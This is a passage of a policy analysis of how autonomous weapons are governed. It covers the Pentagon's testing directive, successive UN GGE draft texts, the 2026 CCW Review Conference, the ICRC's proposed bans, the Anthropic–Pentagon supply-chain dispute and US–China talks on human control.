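There is little public evidence of how well the review works. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 report in which the Congressional Research Service said it knew of no weapon that had gone through the review. In January 2023 a Pentagon official declined to tell civil society groups whether any had. The Pentagon may have reviewed weapons in secret before then, and it may have reviewed more since.

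### Opponents and surprises in the directive

The directive addresses enemy deception explicitly. It requires testing to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will work "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". Its definition of failure includes failures caused by jamming, spoofing, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. A weapon that can't complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or request input from its operator, so a drone without a radio link has to stop.

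To prepare for changing conditions, testers must also confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the software with new data. The armed service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for more tests. Such changes would include snow on the howitzers or stripes on the trucks.

These requirements cover most of the failures described in earlier sections, but the directive sets no maximum error rates. It requires the risk of unintended attacks to be "acceptable" while the weapon still achieves its mission, and leaves officials to decide what that means for each weapon. It also relies heavily on the Pentagon's operational test office, which sets testing standards and judges whether the weapons it oversees have met them. Hegseth's cuts left that office with fewer testers to do the same work.

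### An overdue revision and a new command

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest available.

Annual reviews make sense for software that changes every few weeks, but Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, was worried about the haste. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision compressed testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. He also asked whether it had assessed the danger that adversaries would deliberately cause incidents with autonomous weapons. For example, an adversary could use a pattern that makes an American drone hit a bus in an allied country,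 which could lead that ally to close its bases or airspace to American forces.

The Pentagon is preparing to field many more autonomous systems. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it will have a four-star commander and powers like those of a military service. Hegseth said Ukraine showed the need for a system that can adapt, rather than for one type of drone, and he wants operators and engineers to work together in short cycles.

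The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that gives the Pentagon until 7 January 2027 to nominate a commander and sets 1 October 2027 as the date for initial operations. Such a command needs legislation, though according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress didn't act.

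Its mission statement stresses speed, scale and low cost and does not mention testing. Other offices are responsible for testing, so the omission proves little. A single headquarters might spread news of a failure faster than separate services would. But a four-star officer will argue for rapid fielding, while the test office has lost most of its staff.

### Russia and Türkiye

Russia agrees that humans must control autonomous weapons but wants each state to choose how. Its delegate set out this position at preparatory talks in September 2026, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions and believes the weapons could greatly reduce harm in war.

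Another United Nations transcript shows that Türkiye, a major drone producer, recorded its reservations shortly before the GGE adopted its report. Türkiye does not accept that "control" means constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also rejects any duty to share source code or training data, and it does not want the GGE's work to become the basis for a treaty. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I of 1977, which contains many of the detailed rules on protecting civilians, and says it will conduct legal reviews of weapons only as its own obligations require.

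The American directive doesn't require constant control either. Unlike these two statements, it specifies what a state must check before giving up that control, including how the weapon performs against an enemy trying to deceive it.

### What the experts agreed in September

According to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 states agreed by consensus to the GGE's report, which contains elements for a possible instrument. France reminded the other delegations that the text was not a treaty, but it shows which ideas no state blocked, though any one state could have.

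Three documents show how the text changed, starting with the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025. The ICRC described the next version, from July 2026, in detail. On 3 September, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained a further revision in a session recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Delegations kept negotiating the paragraphs on human control that night, so some of the adopted wording may differ from what he described.

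| Subject | December 2025 draft | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated effects | No use if the effects can't be anticipated and limited as IHL requires | Kept in July, and apparently still mandatory on the last day |
| Predictability and reliability | Not mentioned | Added in July, with clarifications in September |
| Testing | Includes realistic simulations of operational use | Includes realistic and variable operational environments |
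| Area and duration | Limits on area, duration, target types and number of attacks | Probably kept, in wording close to the group's 2023 report |
| Real-time learning | No significant change to mission parameters without human intervention | A paragraph on mission parameters was still there on the last day |
| Type of target | Military objects only | Removed by July |
| Manufacture and transfer | States refrain from making or transferring weapons that can't comply with IHL | Removed in September |

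The rule on anticipated effects does the most to protect people when software encounters something new, such as a bus built on a truck chassis. But states could still dispute the meaning of "as required by IHL", because they already disagree about how certain IHL requires a commander to be.

Predictability and reliability are the main additions. The July draft required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. According to a United Nations transcript of the September debate, Australia supported a qualifier such as "adequately", arguing that the test is whether people know enough to make a lawful judgement. The qualifier is reasonable, since no weapon is perfectly predictable, but it leaves each state to decide what is adequate. Some delegations objected that the terms had no agreed meaning in international humanitarian law, so the chair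 added explanations of what they meant in this context.

The word "variable" improves the testing requirement because an army would have to test in more than one set of conditions, though the text sets no minimum number.

In den Bosch slightly weakened another safeguard. He changed the text to require only that people be able to understand a weapon, because it is hard to ensure that they actually do. An army could meet the new requirement by listing the vehicles it had tested, even if the commander never read the list.

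The limits on area and duration probably remained. In den Bosch said one of the control measures was essentially in line with the group's 2023 report, which asked states to limit target types, duration, area and scale.

The provision on real-time learning doesn't clearly cover changes to what the software recognises as a target. Suppose a drone is assigned to attack howitzers in one valley for 20 minutes, and during the flight its software starts classifying tractors under netting as howitzers. The area, time limit and listed target type haven't changed, so a state could claim that the mission parameters haven't either. Türkiye has stated that the paragraph allows autonomous functions within parameters that a human approved beforehand, which makes this reading easier to defend. A better rule would also cover changes in target recognition.

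Retraining in the field falls under a different provision of the December draft, which says states should review modifications that have a "significant" impact on how a weapon identifies and engages targets. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wanted to delete "significant" because it would let states skip reviews too easily. The coalition has a point, because a developer may consider new training images of striped trucks a minor update, but the retrained drone could then attack a road-maintenance truck. However, if every update needed a full legal review, drones might fly with outdated software for weeks.

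The December draft has no provision on opponents who deceive the weapon. It doesn't mention decoys, spoofing or adversarial patterns, and neither the ICRC nor In den Bosch described any such addition in 2026. The general rules still apply. A commander can anticipate that a drone might attack a patterned bus if other units have reported them, and testing in realistic environments could include an enemy. But a state could meet the testing requirement without using a red team. The Pentagon's directive is stronger on deception. The guiding principles that the GGE itself adopted in 2019 were also stronger in one respect, because they asked states to consider safeguards against hacking and data spoofing.

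Delegations accepted the deletions to reach consensus. In March 2026 Belgium had warned against a "consensus spree" of removing paragraphs, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Even so, Switzerland, Austria and Brazil supported the weakened text as a minimum basis for further work.

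### Two more years of talks

The countries that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met for its Review Conference in November 2026. Jurist reports that they failed to agree on negotiations for a binding treaty because the convention works by consensus and opponents including the United States and Russia blocked them. On 21 November, they instead gave the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) a mandate to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. They will decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after the drafting is finished.

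The United States favoured voluntary norms. A good argument for them is that a binding ban would be hard to verify. Whether a drone selects its own targets can depend on a software setting, which could be changed after an inspection. A ban might therefore restrain only the countries that keep their promises. Voluntary norms are also easier to update as the technology changes, but that makes them easier to abandon. The Pentagon can already waive or rewrite its own directive on autonomous weapons without any other country's consent.

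Russia argued that existing law was enough. IHL already forbids indiscriminate attacks by any weapon, and if autonomous weapons become more accurate than soldiers, new restrictions that delay their use could lead to more civilian deaths. Russia also wants humanitarian concerns balanced against states' defence interests. The obvious objection is that existing law was in force when a Russian drone hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. A new treaty might not have stopped that attack either, but it could have made it harder for Russia to defend using such a drone.

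Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol. Most governments at the conference said the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. Austria had warned in September that differing national interpretations would undermine international law. The statements from Russia and Türkiye support that argument, since both countries accept human control but reserve the right to decide what it means. Austria added that another mandate only to discuss the subject would not settle the remaining disagreements.

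Support for negotiations has grown. Brazil delivered the *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) on behalf of 39 parties to the convention, including itself, France, Germany and Pakistan. By August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties, and over 70 states in all, as ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text. In November it published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes those 98 as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one, so the rise from over 70 partly reflects a broader category.

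States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one without the others, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. They would finish sooner and could keep the paragraphs that were cut to reach consensus. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty, and a similar treaty on autonomous weapons might leave out the countries with the most drones.

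Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward". It goes further than the previous mandate, which only asked for a set of elements. Stop Killer Robots called the outcome diluted and objected that it delayed a ban on weapons that target people. Delay could have serious consequences. If Russia kept launching self-targeting drones at the rate reported in May 2025, it would launch some 29,000 in two years.

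### The ICRC's two proposals

The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiating a binding treaty immediately. In August it had called the draft elements a strong and sufficient basis for a treaty, but wanted two additions because it thought the text should do more than restate existing law.

One addition would ban autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profile represents people in some other way. The wording about triggers closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. The ICRC thinks such weapons would put civilians, the wounded or surrendering soldiers at significant risk in almost any realistic battle. It also fears that police forces would adopt the weapons, and that criminals and armed groups would get hold of them.

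Under this rule, a drone could still search for tanks, but a person would have to select each soldier it attacked. An army short of troops that had to defend a trench against infantry would lose a useful weapon, especially if jamming had cut the links to its drones. The ban would still be easier to apply than a rule that allowed the weapon only when it could recognise surrender, and nobody has shown that software can do that reliably.

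The ICRC's other proposed addition would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. The law also lets armies attack objects that are military because of their use, purpose or location, such as a bakery van carrying ammunition or a bridge on a supply route. The status of those objects can change within an hour while their appearance stays the same. Under the proposal, a person would have to select them as targets.

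The December draft had limited use to "military objects", which the ICRC treats as the same restriction, but the July draft dropped that limit. The proposal would stop armies from programming drones to attack vans or propane tanks, but it wouldn't stop a drone from mistaking a tractor for a howitzer. It would also do less for civilians on the shared road, where army trucks are military by nature but look much like civilian ones. Protecting those civilians would still require testing and limits on where the drone may search.

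### When a supplier sets the limits

A company can restrict how customers use its technology even when no treaty does. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Pentagon policy requires suppliers to allow "any lawful use" of their models, and Anthropic had rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

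The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. An army that plans an operation with a model needs to know that its supplier won't alter the model or make it refuse a task halfway through. There is also a democratic argument that elected governments, not companies, should decide how a country defends itself. But any supplier that can update a model after delivery has the same power to influence it, even if the supplier accepts every use. The Pentagon could reduce that risk by controlling the updates itself, whatever uses the contract allows.

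The security argument for Anthropic's limit is that using a model to choose targets when it isn't reliable enough endangers the soldiers beside it as well as civilians. The developer may also know the model's weaknesses better than the buyer does. The limit would have had little effect on most current attack drones, which run small recognition models. It matters more for the software that connects sensors, commanders and weapons, but even there one company's refusal protects people only until the army finds another supplier.

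Courts have ruled differently on two designations made under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one, and accepted the government's security argument. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

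### What Washington and Beijing left unwritten

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

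Without a written text, neither government can hold the other to a particular meaning of "involved". The word could mean that a person approves every attack, which would rule out drones that select their own targets. It could also mean that a commander chooses the area and launches the drone, in which case the United States would not have to change its directive.
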